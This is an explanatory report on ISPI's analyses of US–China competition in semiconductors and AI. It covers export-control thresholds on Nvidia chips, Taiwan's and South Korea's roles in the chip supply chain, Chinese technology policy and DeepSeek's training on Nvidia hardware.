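# ISPI's analysis of US–China technology competition in semiconductors and AI

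## What is ISPI, and what has it published on the US–China technology rivalry?

The Istituto per gli Studi di Politica Internazionale (ISPI, in English the Institute for International Political Studies) is Italy's oldest think tank, based in Milan. Its researchers study foreign policy and the world economy. Since 2019 they have also followed the technology rivalry between the United States and China, especially in artificial intelligence (AI) and the semiconductors it runs on. A semiconductor, or chip, is an electronic circuit on a thin slice of material, usually silicon, that computes or stores data.

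*The US-China technology war and its effects on Europe*, published by the Madrid institute Real Instituto Elcano, dates the start of the contest to the end of the Obama presidency and identifies two aims in American policy. The first is to stop China from catching up by blocking the transfer of technology, and the second is to lengthen the American lead by subsidising production at home. Chips matter to both aims because only a handful of companies can make the best ones.

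### History and funding

A group of young scholars from the universities of Milan and Pavia launched ISPI on 27 March 1934 to offer fascist Italy a centre for the study of foreign politics, modelled on institutes in London and New York. They soon needed money, and in February 1935 they met Alberto Pirelli, a son of the tyre company's founder, who helped them find it. Pirelli also persuaded Mussolini to let the institute use Palazzo Clerici in Milan, where it is still based. The Second World War interrupted its activities, which resumed in 1949.

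ISPI's president is Mariangela Zappia, an ambassador. The institute has separate research centres for subjects including Asia, cybersecurity and business scenarios. It also teaches about 1,500 students. Under a 1969 agreement with the Italian foreign ministry, it began a year-long course for candidates to the diplomatic service.

The ministry has also paid for research, including *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (2019), which Fabio Rugge edited for ISPI and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Rugge headed ISPI's Centre on Cybersecurity, which the institute promotes jointly with Leonardo, an Italian defence and aerospace group. In 2026 ISPI wrote a report on Chinese investment in Italy for the Osservatorio di Politica Internazionale, which supplies analysis to both houses of parliament and the foreign ministry. Emanuele Rossi described the report in *Meno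 acquisizioni, più selettività. La nuova stagione degli investimenti cinesi in Italia* (2026), an article for the magazine Formiche.

These backers have interests in the subject. The ministry manages Italy's relations with Beijing and Washington. In 2019 Italy became the only G7 country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, but the Meloni government later declined to renew the agreement. A defence company stands to gain when governments treat new technology as a security matter.

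Rossi recounts that the Chinese company ChemChina took control of Pirelli in 2015 for €7.1 billion, still the largest Chinese investment in Italy. Eighty years earlier, the firm's heir had helped ISPI find its first large funds. This historical link does not show that Pirelli pays for ISPI's research on China today.

The opinions in the 2019 book are the authors' alone, according to its imprint page. This disclaimer identifies who is responsible for the text but doesn't explain how ISPI and its partners choose their topics.

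### Formats and whose view they give

The format of an ISPI text usually shows whose opinion it presents. An edited report is a book of chapters by different specialists, who are responsible for their own chapters and can disagree with one another. The institute's leadership contributes through the introduction. Giampiero Massolo, then ISPI's president, signed the introduction to the 2019 book with John R. Allen, then president of Brookings. ISPI also publishes annual reports, such as *Europe in the Age of Insecurity*.

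An ISPI dossier is a set of short commentaries on one question by several authors, each responsible for one piece. A single commentary has one author, and other outlets sometimes carry it. For instance, the magazine Southworld published Paola Morselli's commentary on chip competition in Asia as *Chip. Competition in Asia is becoming fierce* (2023).

ISPI's briefings on Asia combine the institute's own views with those of named scholars. *Trump 2.0, Seen from Asia* (2024) gives the institute's judgement in an unsigned passage headed "Our take", and then a South Korean and a Japanese scholar each answer one question under their own names. Only the "Our take" passage can fairly count as ISPI's view.

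Alberto Guidi made *Chip War*, a data feature that explains semiconductors largely through charts, for the website of the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. It is useful on the size of the industry, but it appeared in a newspaper under Guidi's name, which is not enough to treat it as ISPI's position.

### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

ISPI published two books on the rivalry in 2019. In *China's Race to Global Technology Leadership*, the economist Alessia Amighini (2019) treated the trade war then under way as a small part of a struggle for world leadership, with technology as China's preferred means of competing. Rugge's book with Brookings, published in November, covered military power and international stability.

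None of the seven chapter titles in Rugge mentions semiconductors. In 2019 the argument was about 5G mobile networks, cyberattacks and the military uses of AI. Massolo and Allen began from the claim that whoever first exploits the new technologies will be first to gain a strategic advantage. On that view, technology becomes a foundation of sovereignty on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

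Rugge was less sure that anyone would win. Some of the dangers in his chapter come from weapons that could give one side an edge, such as hypersonic missiles, which existing defences apparently cannot stop. Others come from confusion: commanders may not know who has attacked them, a strike on one system may disturb another because civilian, military and even nuclear systems are connected, and events may surprise everybody. If technology adds to the fog of war in these ways, a technological lead may not bring victory.

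Rugge drew a comparison with the Futurists, the Italian artists who glorified speed in 1909, a few years before Europe's armies became stuck in trenches. He also cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

The book's contributors disagree about how political systems affect technological leadership. In 1983 Ronald Reagan could assume that American technology would stay ahead of the Soviet Union's. By 2019, Rugge wrote, democracies faced rivals who rejected their model and still developed strategic technology very well, helped by control over private companies and longer-term planning. In the last chapter, Samuele Dominioni argued that economic and political weaknesses will keep authoritarian states from leading in the long run unless they become more pluralistic through reform. Both could be right, since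 Rugge described present strengths and Dominioni predicted eventual limits. But Dominioni gave no timeframe, so his prediction is hard to test.

In their writing on 5G, Tom Wheeler and David Simpson objected to Washington's fixation on the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. They argued that excluding a Chinese supplier does not make a network safe, and that companies should have a duty of care for cybersecurity, backed by new regulation. Mariarosaria Taddeo argued that conventional deterrence works badly in cyberspace and risks escalation, because attacking there is cheaper and easier than defending. She called for a different kind of deterrence and norms for state behavior.

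The remaining chapters deal more directly with AI and the battlefield. Gabriele Rizzo urged Western forces to prepare for "hyperwar", in which machines fight so fast that there is almost no time for decisions. Tom Stefanick covered research, mainly in the United States and China, on AI for electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals. The research had not yet produced concrete applications. John Villasenor pointed out that AI can detect faked videos and block automated accounts as well as produce them.

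By 2023 the focus had shifted to chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration had extended its export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them, to advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them. In mid-2023 Morselli argued in Southworld that Asian governments were competing hard for chip factories, and that not every American ally would give up the Chinese market to please Washington.

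Japan is a good example of the competition. It held half of the world chip market in the 1990s and about a tenth when Morselli wrote. Tokyo was then aiming to more than triple sales of domestically made chips, to $112 billion by 2030. It had attracted a plant worth about $7 billion from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and a smaller one from South Korea's Samsung, and the American memory maker Micron had announced a $3.6 billion investment. Such announcements are better evidence of governments' goals than of future results.

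ISPI's annual report *Europe in the Age of Insecurity*, published after war broke out between Israel and Hamas in late 2023, places the rivalry within a broader argument that nearby wars and competition among the big powers have left Europe feeling less secure. It also considers what options Europe has.

In a briefing on 20 November 2024, after Donald Trump's re-election, ISPI expected a harder line on China, more bilateral deals and less American military engagement in the Indo-Pacific. It also noted Trump's complaint that Taiwan had taken advantage of the US economy through its chip industry. But it added that Elon Musk and other business figures close to Trump had large investments in China, which might soften his policy.

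The briefing cites a forecast by the consultancy BCG that goods trade between the United States and China will shrink by $197 billion by 2032, while American trade with Southeast Asia will grow by $201 billion. BCG also expected China's trade with Southeast Asia to grow by about $616 billion. If the forecast is roughly right, much of the lost trade may move through Southeast Asia instead of disappearing.

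The most recent text is the 2026 report on Chinese investment in Italy, by Filippo Fasulo, Morselli and Michele Danesi. According to Rossi's summary, Chinese companies in Europe have largely stopped buying established firms and now build their own factories, but Italy has failed to attract this new investment in batteries and electric cars.

### How an AI chip gets made

Much of the argument over chips is about chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. Most chips never pass through the tightest chokepoints. Guidi puts worldwide sales at more than a trillion chips a year, about 140 for every person on Earth, and gives an estimate that the number will double by the end of the decade, when the industry would be worth $1.4 trillion. The great majority of chips are mature chips, which manufacturers make with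 older processes for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Large AI models are trained and run on advanced chips, which need the newest processes.

The company that designs an AI chip usually owns no chip factory. Nvidia, the leading American firm in the field, designs its processors and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange billions of tiny switches called transistors. American companies dominate EDA software. In *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, written for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, Francesca Maremonti (2026) urges Europe and Taiwan to plan together for autonomy in this software, which suggests how exposed both are at the design stage.

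The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry uses light to print the pattern onto silicon, a process called lithography. Workers coat a silicon disc with a light-sensitive layer, a machine projects the pattern onto it, and chemicals remove the parts the pattern leaves unprotected. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers.

How fine the lines can be depends mainly on the wavelength of the light. Engineers use this rule:

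smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k represents the difficulty of the process. A realistic value for k is 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide in one exposure. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, so their lines can be about 12 nanometres wide, less than a third of the DUV width.

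EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells such machines, and it needs a Dutch licence to export them. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* calls ASML the single source of the lithography machines that advanced chips require. ASML does have competitors in DUV machines, which Nikon and Canon of Japan also make.

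A factory without EUV machines can also get well below the 43-nanometre limit of a single DUV exposure by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn. The method is expensive because each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so more chips fail.

TSMC has a near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips, though published estimates differ slightly. Morselli gave Taiwan 90% of the most advanced production in 2023, the Stimson Center gives TSMC alone 92%, and ISDP (2025), a Swedish institute, gives Taiwan 95%. The estimates depend on the year and on which chips are counted as the most advanced.

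ISDP also says Taiwan makes 60% of the world's semiconductors, but that figure looks more like Taiwan's share of the foundry business, which excludes chips that companies such as Samsung and Intel make to their own designs. The US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2019, according to Morselli in Southworld.

AI processors need very fast memory beside them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips vertically, close enough to the processor to feed it data at great speed. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron. The two Korean firms make all their chips with American equipment, which gives Washington leverage over products that never enter the United States. They also have a lot to lose in China, where, by Morselli's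 figures, factories made about 40% of Samsung's NAND chips, which store data permanently, and 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM, the type of working memory that includes HBM.

The processor and its memory then go into one package, which goes into a server. A data centre connects thousands of these servers with fast cables so that they can work together on one AI model. The data centre's owner can rent out its computing power over the internet, so a customer in another country can use a chip that never enters that country. A rule about shipping goods does not by itself prevent this.

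## How does ISPI explain US chip export controls and Taiwan's role in them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the American chip controls on 7 October 2022. They apply mainly to things that cross a border and largely exclude rented computing power. ISPI has written less about the wording of the rules than about their effects on Asian governments and companies, but small changes in the wording have determined which chips China could buy.

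### What the rules cover

Under the 2022 rules, a company needs a licence to send China the most advanced chips or computers that contain them. It also needs one to supply machines, parts or software to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. BIS set the threshold at roughly 16 nanometres for logic chips, which calculate instead of storing data. The thresholds for memory are 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 layers for storage chips.

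The rules also restrict "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies. An American engineer may not help one of these factories without a licence, even if none of its machines are American. American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. If a manufacturer uses certain American software, technology or equipment to make a chip, the chip can need a US licence. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI processor above the limits and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs Washington's permission to deliver it because TSMC uses American machines. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary from Cambridge University Press, explains that the rule reaches so far because every high-end chip in the world had some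 direct or indirect American connection, and China had no substitutes of the same quality.

A foundry can't always tell what a chip is for or who will end up with it. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that a chip of the 16-nanometre class or better was a restricted AI chip until someone showed otherwise. According to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC restrizioni in arrivo per i chip AI*, TSMC stopped supplying China with AI chips made with its more advanced processes, except through officially approved packaging companies. The 16-nanometre process was already old by then, as TSMC was selling 3-nanometre chips and developing 2-nanometre ones.

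### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

In October 2022 BIS took two measurements of an AI chip. One was a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Shorter numbers are quicker to process, so a count of operations alone would make a chip that uses them look more powerful than it is. The other measurement was how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

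Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold, so it met both conditions for requiring a licence. Nvidia then slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the A800, which had the same score but did not need a licence.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also began to measure performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise get around the limit by joining several small, powerful chips together. A chip with a score of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and BIS added further bands for chips somewhat below these levels.

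Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export-control bands. Its score of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 where one band starts, and its density of about 2.9 is under the 3.2 where another starts.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Under the October 2022 test | Under the October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
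| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The H20 calculates slowly for an AI chip but has very fast memory, so it is better suited to running AI models than to training them. Neither version of the test measured memory speed.

### What the controls are for

CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* says the official aims of the October 2022 controls were to restrict China's access to high-end chips with potential military uses, and to limit its supercomputers and its ability to make advanced chips. Until then, Washington had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, an approach that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale". In September 2022 Sullivan said the United States now needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* interprets the controls as intended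 more to degrade China's AI capabilities over time than to stop its progress at once. Massolo and Allen opened ISPI's 2019 book with a similar claim, that the first to exploit new technology gains a strategic advantage.

Morselli gave a more commercial explanation in a 2023 commentary that Southworld carried, writing that American subsidies were meant to bring chip production home and export controls to keep the Chinese industry from taking over the market.

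The thresholds fit the official account better. A government that wanted to protect market share would worry about mature chips, since those are most of what the world buys. Guidi points out that China's share of production capacity is larger for chips with bigger transistors and negligible at the leading edge. The 2022 rules left most of the mature chip business alone. Still, protecting market share and protecting national security are hard to separate in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that policymakers in both countries see chips and AI as critical to both economic competitiveness and national security.

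Morselli's account of the risks is better supported. She argued that American restrictions alone can't shut Beijing out because so many countries contribute to a chip. Washington therefore campaigned for help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines, and Japan agreed after some hesitation to limit exports of 23 types. Washington could try to use the foreign direct product rule to restrict allies' exports without their agreement, but that would strain relations with them. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

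South Korea had more to lose. China and Hong Kong bought 60% of its chip exports, by Morselli's figures, and the United States only 7.7%. Samsung and SK Hynix also needed American machines for their factories in China, and Washington had given them a one-year exemption, due to expire in October 2023. Both companies wanted American subsidies for new plants in the United States. Morselli described the conditions attached to the subsidies as a ban on expanding in countries such as China. Guidi states them more exactly, saying that a company that took the money could not increase its advanced capacity there by more than 5% for ten years.

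Morselli expected Washington to extend the exemption, and it did so in October 2023, with no end date. She also reported that the Korean companies were worried about how long such favours would last. Their worry proved justified in August 2025, when BIS announced that it would withdraw the open-ended permission at the end of the year. BIS then replaced the permission with annual approvals.

### From refusals to paid licences

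The Biden administration kept tightening export controls until it left office. On 2 December 2024 it restricted exports of HBM, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, to all of China and updated the list of restricted chipmaking tools. CSIS called these late changes a "bombshell". A Chinese company that could get processors made in China would still need memory for them. The foreign direct product rule extended the new limit to Korean memory.

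Donald Trump's second administration at first tightened the controls further. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, with a 25% share for the government. The H200's score is more than three times the limit BIS had set and nearly seven times the H20's score.

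BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. For chips with a score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Because of the testing, an H200 made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going on to China, which allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff that Trump put on such imports.

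Permission to sell did not lead to steady trade. *Where the success of South Korea in memory chips comes from*, a page of chip news from the Italian online magazine Startmag, reports that Nvidia halted H200 production for China under pressure from both governments, after Beijing imposed its own restrictions. It also reports that Nvidia, pressed by the Trump administration, cut more than half of the Asian customers it had authorised to buy its AI chips. Some of the pressure had shifted from which chips Nvidia sold to who bought them. Controls based on a performance score do not stop a company in a third country from buying chips legally and passing them on, and Startmag mentions a Thai company suspected of smuggling servers with Nvidia chips into China.

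In a November 2024 briefing, ISPI expected a harder US line on China. On chips, that was right only until July 2025, when Washington reversed its position on the H20. ISPI also predicted more bilateral deals and warned that business figures close to Trump might moderate his policy. Those two expectations proved more accurate, although ISPI had Elon Musk in mind and the company that gained most from the reversal was Nvidia.

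Morselli's commentary was less accurate about where the controls were likely to weaken. She focused on allies with too much business in China. Those allies did hesitate, but Washington made the largest relaxation. The revenue shares are also hard to reconcile with the view, in Amighini's 2019 book, that the trade war was a small part of a struggle over technological leadership. In 2025 the American government treated an advanced chip partly as something to trade with. A government seeking the largest possible lead would not normally give up part of it for a 15% or 25% share of revenue.

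### Taiwan's industry and its security guarantee

Morselli wrote about Taiwan when American politicians were calling their country's dependence on Taiwanese chips "unsafe" because China might invade. Senior Taiwanese officials had reportedly asked the United States to tone this down. Warren Buffett, the American investor, had just sold his TSMC shares because of the geopolitical risk. TSMC was announcing projects in Arizona worth $40 billion, and Japan and Europe were also attracting chip factories. Morselli concluded that Taiwan had "something to worry about" and did not want to lose its most profitable industry and its security guarantee.

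The sentence contains an economic claim and a military one. The economic claim is easy to support. In 2024 TSMC contributed 7.3% of Taiwan's GDP, 13.4% of its exports and 12.3% of its national income tax, according to Daily Maverick (2025), a South African newspaper. With GDP at $814 billion, TSMC's contribution to it was about $59 billion.

The military claim depends on the "silicon shield", the hypothesis that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters an attack on the island. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), from the University of Trier, traces the phrase to the journalist Craig Addison. It puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductor output at only about a fifth, so any deterrent effect has to come from TSMC's near-monopoly on the advanced chips used in AI and modern weapons.

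Chips could protect Taiwan in two ways. Beijing might hold back because a war would cut off chips that China needs, or because the United States would fight to keep its own supply. New factories in Arizona weaken the American reason to fight, but they barely affect China's reason to hold back, since American law would keep the best Arizona chips out of China anyway.

The export controls have already partly weakened China's reason for restraint. If TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, Beijing has less to lose from a war that stops TSMC's production, though it would still lose a great many ordinary chips and the electronics built around them. The US plan to bring chip production home also weakens the shield, by reducing America's stake in Taiwan. Morselli discussed both policies in the same commentary but saw a danger to Taiwan only in the plan to bring production home.

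There is also reason to doubt that chips ever deterred Beijing much. The People's Republic has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987. Guidi notes that Xi Jinping wants unification by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. If Chinese leaders see Taiwan as a matter of national unity, they may accept an enormous economic loss to get it, as governments have done in other wars. The fact that China has not attacked does not settle the question, because American military power and the difficulty of crossing the strait would also explain it. *The Silicon Shield Erosion* (Simov, 2025), a paper for the Swedish institute ISDP, attributes belief in the shield to "certain experts" and argues that whatever protection it gives is weakening.

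### TSMC's plants abroad

Events since 2023 have supported Morselli's worry about industry moving away. By March 2025, TSMC had raised its US investment commitment to $165 billion, and Startmag reports a further $100 billion for four more plants in Arizona. If the $100 billion is all new money, the total is $265 billion, more than six times the figure Morselli used.

Washington has also become more demanding. In January 2026 it reached a trade agreement with Taipei under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, and threatened 100% tariffs on companies that did not build there. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that moving 40% was impossible.

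*Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, anticipated this kind of pressure. It argues that the strength that makes Taiwan important can also be used against it, through tariffs and costly concessions. It interpreted Trump's proposal to invest in the American chipmaker Intel as a sign that Washington did not want to rely on TSMC alone. The US government has since become an Intel shareholder, and Startmag reports that Trump announced a deal for Intel to help design and produce chips for Apple, one of TSMC's most important customers.

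Investment announcements exaggerate how much production has already moved. Guidi wrote in 2023 that TSMC aimed to produce 3-nanometre chips in Arizona by 2026, but TSMC later delayed this to 2027. The company introduces each new process in Taiwan first, close to its main research centre, so its American plants lag behind. As long as this continues, Taiwan can lose a good deal of production and still be the only place that makes the newest chips.

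The plant in Dresden poses even less of a threat to that position, because no government would rethink the defence of Taiwan over its chips. It will make 12 to 28 nanometre chips, mostly for cars and industrial machines, and production should begin in 2027. TSMC owns 70% of the plant, and the German companies Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch company NXP own 10% each.

Suppliers may matter more than any single factory. Decode39, an Italian outlet on geopolitics, reported from the Semicon Taiwan trade fair that TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Germany and elsewhere is beginning to draw its network of suppliers abroad. Taiwanese equipment makers have to expand at home to meet demand from the AI boom while some of their biggest customers are building overseas. A chip factory is hard to run far from the people who repair its machines and supply its gases, which has helped keep the industry in Taiwan.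 If the suppliers settle in Arizona, the next plant there will be easier to build.

The effects on TSMC and Taiwan can also differ. TSMC keeps the profits from a plant it owns in Arizona, but the wages, the exports and part of the tax go to the United States. Morselli treated the company's announcements as a response to the same fears that Taiwan had. They may protect TSMC from tariffs and war but leave Taiwan with less of both things she said it wanted to keep.

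### South Korea's memory chips

ISPI has also published a report on memory chips, the other component that AI processors require. According to Startmag's summary, AI has made memory chips a crucial strategic component and South Korea, through Samsung and SK Hynix, a leader of the global supply chain. In 2023, Morselli presented the two companies mainly as caught between American subsidies and Chinese customers, but demand for AI has since strengthened their position. Startmag reports that SK Hynix has passed $1 trillion in market value, and that South Korea has launched a plan worth nearly $600 billion with the two companies to expand memory production.

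The University of Navarra's *The ‘Ramaggedon’* estimates that the three companies that dominate HBM control about 95% of the world market for all working memory. Samsung and SK Hynix hold about 35% each, which leaves roughly a quarter for the American company Micron. The United States therefore has a large memory maker but no foundry company that can match TSMC.

Memory and processors are both chokepoints, because a shortage of either limits how many AI chips can be finished. Each Nvidia H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC joins to the processor on its packaging lines. If TSMC made a million H200 processors but the memory companies supplied only 4.5 million stacks, Nvidia could finish just 750,000 chips. A blockade of Taiwan would also hurt the Korean memory companies, because their most valuable memory could not be packaged.

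The concentration that gives South Korea influence also leaves it exposed. AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, warns in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that South Korea is highly sensitive to global technology cycles because memory chips dominate its exports. Morselli was writing during a downturn in the cycle, when Korean chip exports had been falling for months. AMRO also lists US technology controls and possible tariffs as risks. It would like South Korea to make more logic chips, but it finds that the country has too few chip designers, weak links between universities and industry, and underdeveloped smaller firms.

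## What does ISPI say about China's technology policy, and have the controls held China back?

*China's Race to Global Technology Leadership*, edited by Amighini, is ISPI's fullest account of Chinese technology policy. It dates from May 2019, more than three years before the American chip controls, and was finished just as Washington was putting Huawei on an export blacklist.

### The 2019 book

In the introduction, Paolo Magri, then ISPI's executive vice-president, described the trade war as part of a wider struggle for leadership in which China was challenging the United States in technology, traditionally America's greatest strength. He also saw competition between China's economic model, in which the Communist Party sets goals that businesses follow, and that of the West, where governments mostly leave innovation to the market. Magri noted that 26 of the world's top 50 start-ups were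 Chinese and 16 American, and that Huawei and ZTE had been first with the technology for commercial 5G. These were signs of China's commercial strength in 2019, but none concerned chips.

Amighini was more doubtful in her own chapter. According to Magri's summary, she found China better at improving existing technologies than at producing disruptive ones, which can transform the whole economy. She put more weight on how firms and institutions use knowledge than on money, since only the United States spent more than China on research and development. She cited the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall, who thought most Chinese firms were too hierarchical to give employees much room for creativity. Chinese science also ranked well below that of the other G20 countries in publication impact and international collaboration.

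The studies she collected show mixed results for state involvement. Small companies with grants from Innofund, a government programme, produced more innovations than similar firms without them. But private companies got better returns from their research than state-owned ones. Beijing had also made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese firms to obtain their technology. When new fuel-economy rules arrived, the Chinese firms with such ventures reduced quality and price relative to their rivals. On this evidence, public grants helped more than state ownership or forced partnerships.

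Yu Jie, writing about how Chinese technology would affect alliances, argued that the United States could not blockade China alone and that Trump's readiness to tear up agreements made help from allies unlikely. Despite American warnings, telecoms companies in Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines were already testing or preparing to use Huawei's 5G equipment, which was cheap and advanced. She also thought the Party's control over business and its weak respect for the law would put off other partners. The Netherlands and Japan did later restrict chipmaking machines, but under Biden, so this does not show whether she was right about Trump.

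James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CSIS, was the most sceptical about China's rise. He wrote that Huawei could not build 5G systems without American components, and that a complete break would hurt China more than the United States. He blamed America's decline largely on cuts to public research since the 1990s, and warned that blocking technology transfers could at best slow that decline.

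Lewis noted that the American economy stayed about $7 trillion larger than China's from 2013 to 2017. This argument is weaker than it looks, because in his own table China's GDP rose from 57% to 63% of America's in those years. If both economies had kept growing at those rates, China would have caught up in about twenty years.

Lewis also thought that advantage in AI came from building applications, which required access to data. He compared Facebook's 3.4 billion users with China's smaller population and saw no clear Chinese lead. The later chip controls are based on a different theory, that computing power is the scarce resource.

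The last two chapters are case studies. Fabio Indeo showed that China had become the largest producer and exporter of solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles, and accounted for over 45% of world investment in renewable energy in 2017. Energy has since become more relevant to AI because data centres need so much electricity, and Federica Meta's *Superintelligenza, la sfida Usa-Cina sulle infrastrutture* (2026) treats it as part of the AI contest alongside chips and data centres. Paolo Giudici compared online lending platforms in China and Italy and concluded that the platforms needed to measure credit risk more accurately.

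### From Made in China 2025 to the new five-year plan

Made in China 2025 was the policy that most alarmed Western governments in 2019. Beijing launched it in 2015 as the first of several ten-year plans. It covered ten sectors, including information technology, robotics and aerospace, and set a target of 70% domestic supply for core components and key materials by 2025. The government used subsidies, directed credit and protection from foreign competitors, and it encouraged companies to buy technology abroad. Yu Jie gave the example of SMIC, China's largest foundry, which received more than $100 million in subsidies in 2017. She noticed that officials had stopped using the plan's name under American pressure but had kept the policy.

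Much larger sums went through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys stakes in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The state and its partners put about 139 billion yuan into the first round in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion into the third in 2024, nearly $100 billion in all. The money did not always go where Beijing wanted, and in 2022 investigators detained several of the fund's managers on suspicion of corruption.

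A separate AI plan followed in 2017. Its goals were to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and turn China into the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Self-reliance is an old aim in Chinese policy, but American controls have made it more urgent. Filippo Fasulo, who co-heads ISPI's geoeconomics centre, listed AI and semiconductors under "technological insecurity" in *Lo scenario geopolitico della Cina*, slides for the Lombard employers' association. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since Washington restricted advanced chips, as DigiChina's *Forum* at Stanford points out. *China's aim to surpass US technological power* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, interprets the plan's goal as making China the world's dominant technological power. It adds that Chinese companies have so far done better at applied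 technologies than at the frontier, which is close to what Amighini found seven years earlier.

Santucci (2026) reports in *L'arma segreta di Pechino è il calcolo* that Beijing also wants to quadruple its AI computing capacity by the end of the decade. Officials can get data centres built more easily than they can get the chips to fill them. Schaefer concludes in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* that policymakers will have to wait for progress at SMIC and CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory.

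### DeepSeek's chips

The best-known case against the controls is DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone can download it. In CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller judged R1 nearly as good as the top closed American models and much cheaper to develop. American technology shares fell sharply, and the Nasdaq lost 3.1% in a day.

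But DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 rather than on Chinese chips, and BIS did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy papers. The H800 is a version of the powerful H100 that Nvidia made for China, like the A800, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek had reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s that it stockpiled before the first controls. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules had a gap, but we can learn little from it about what a Chinese company can do without Nvidia.

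The engineering was still impressive. R1 builds on a model called V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of V3 consists of small networks called experts, and only a few of them process each fragment of text, so the model uses about 37 billion parameters (5.5%) at a time. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

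DeepSeek says training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which comes to about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. This widely quoted figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips.

Bansemer and Miller think the shortage of computing power probably prompted some of these savings. If so, the controls partly backfired. However, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them too and apply them to many more chips. Greater efficiency reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, but having more computing power is still an advantage.

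In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. The controls haven't stopped China from building very good AI. It is hard to know how much smaller the gap would be without them, because there is no comparison case in which China had free access to Nvidia's chips.

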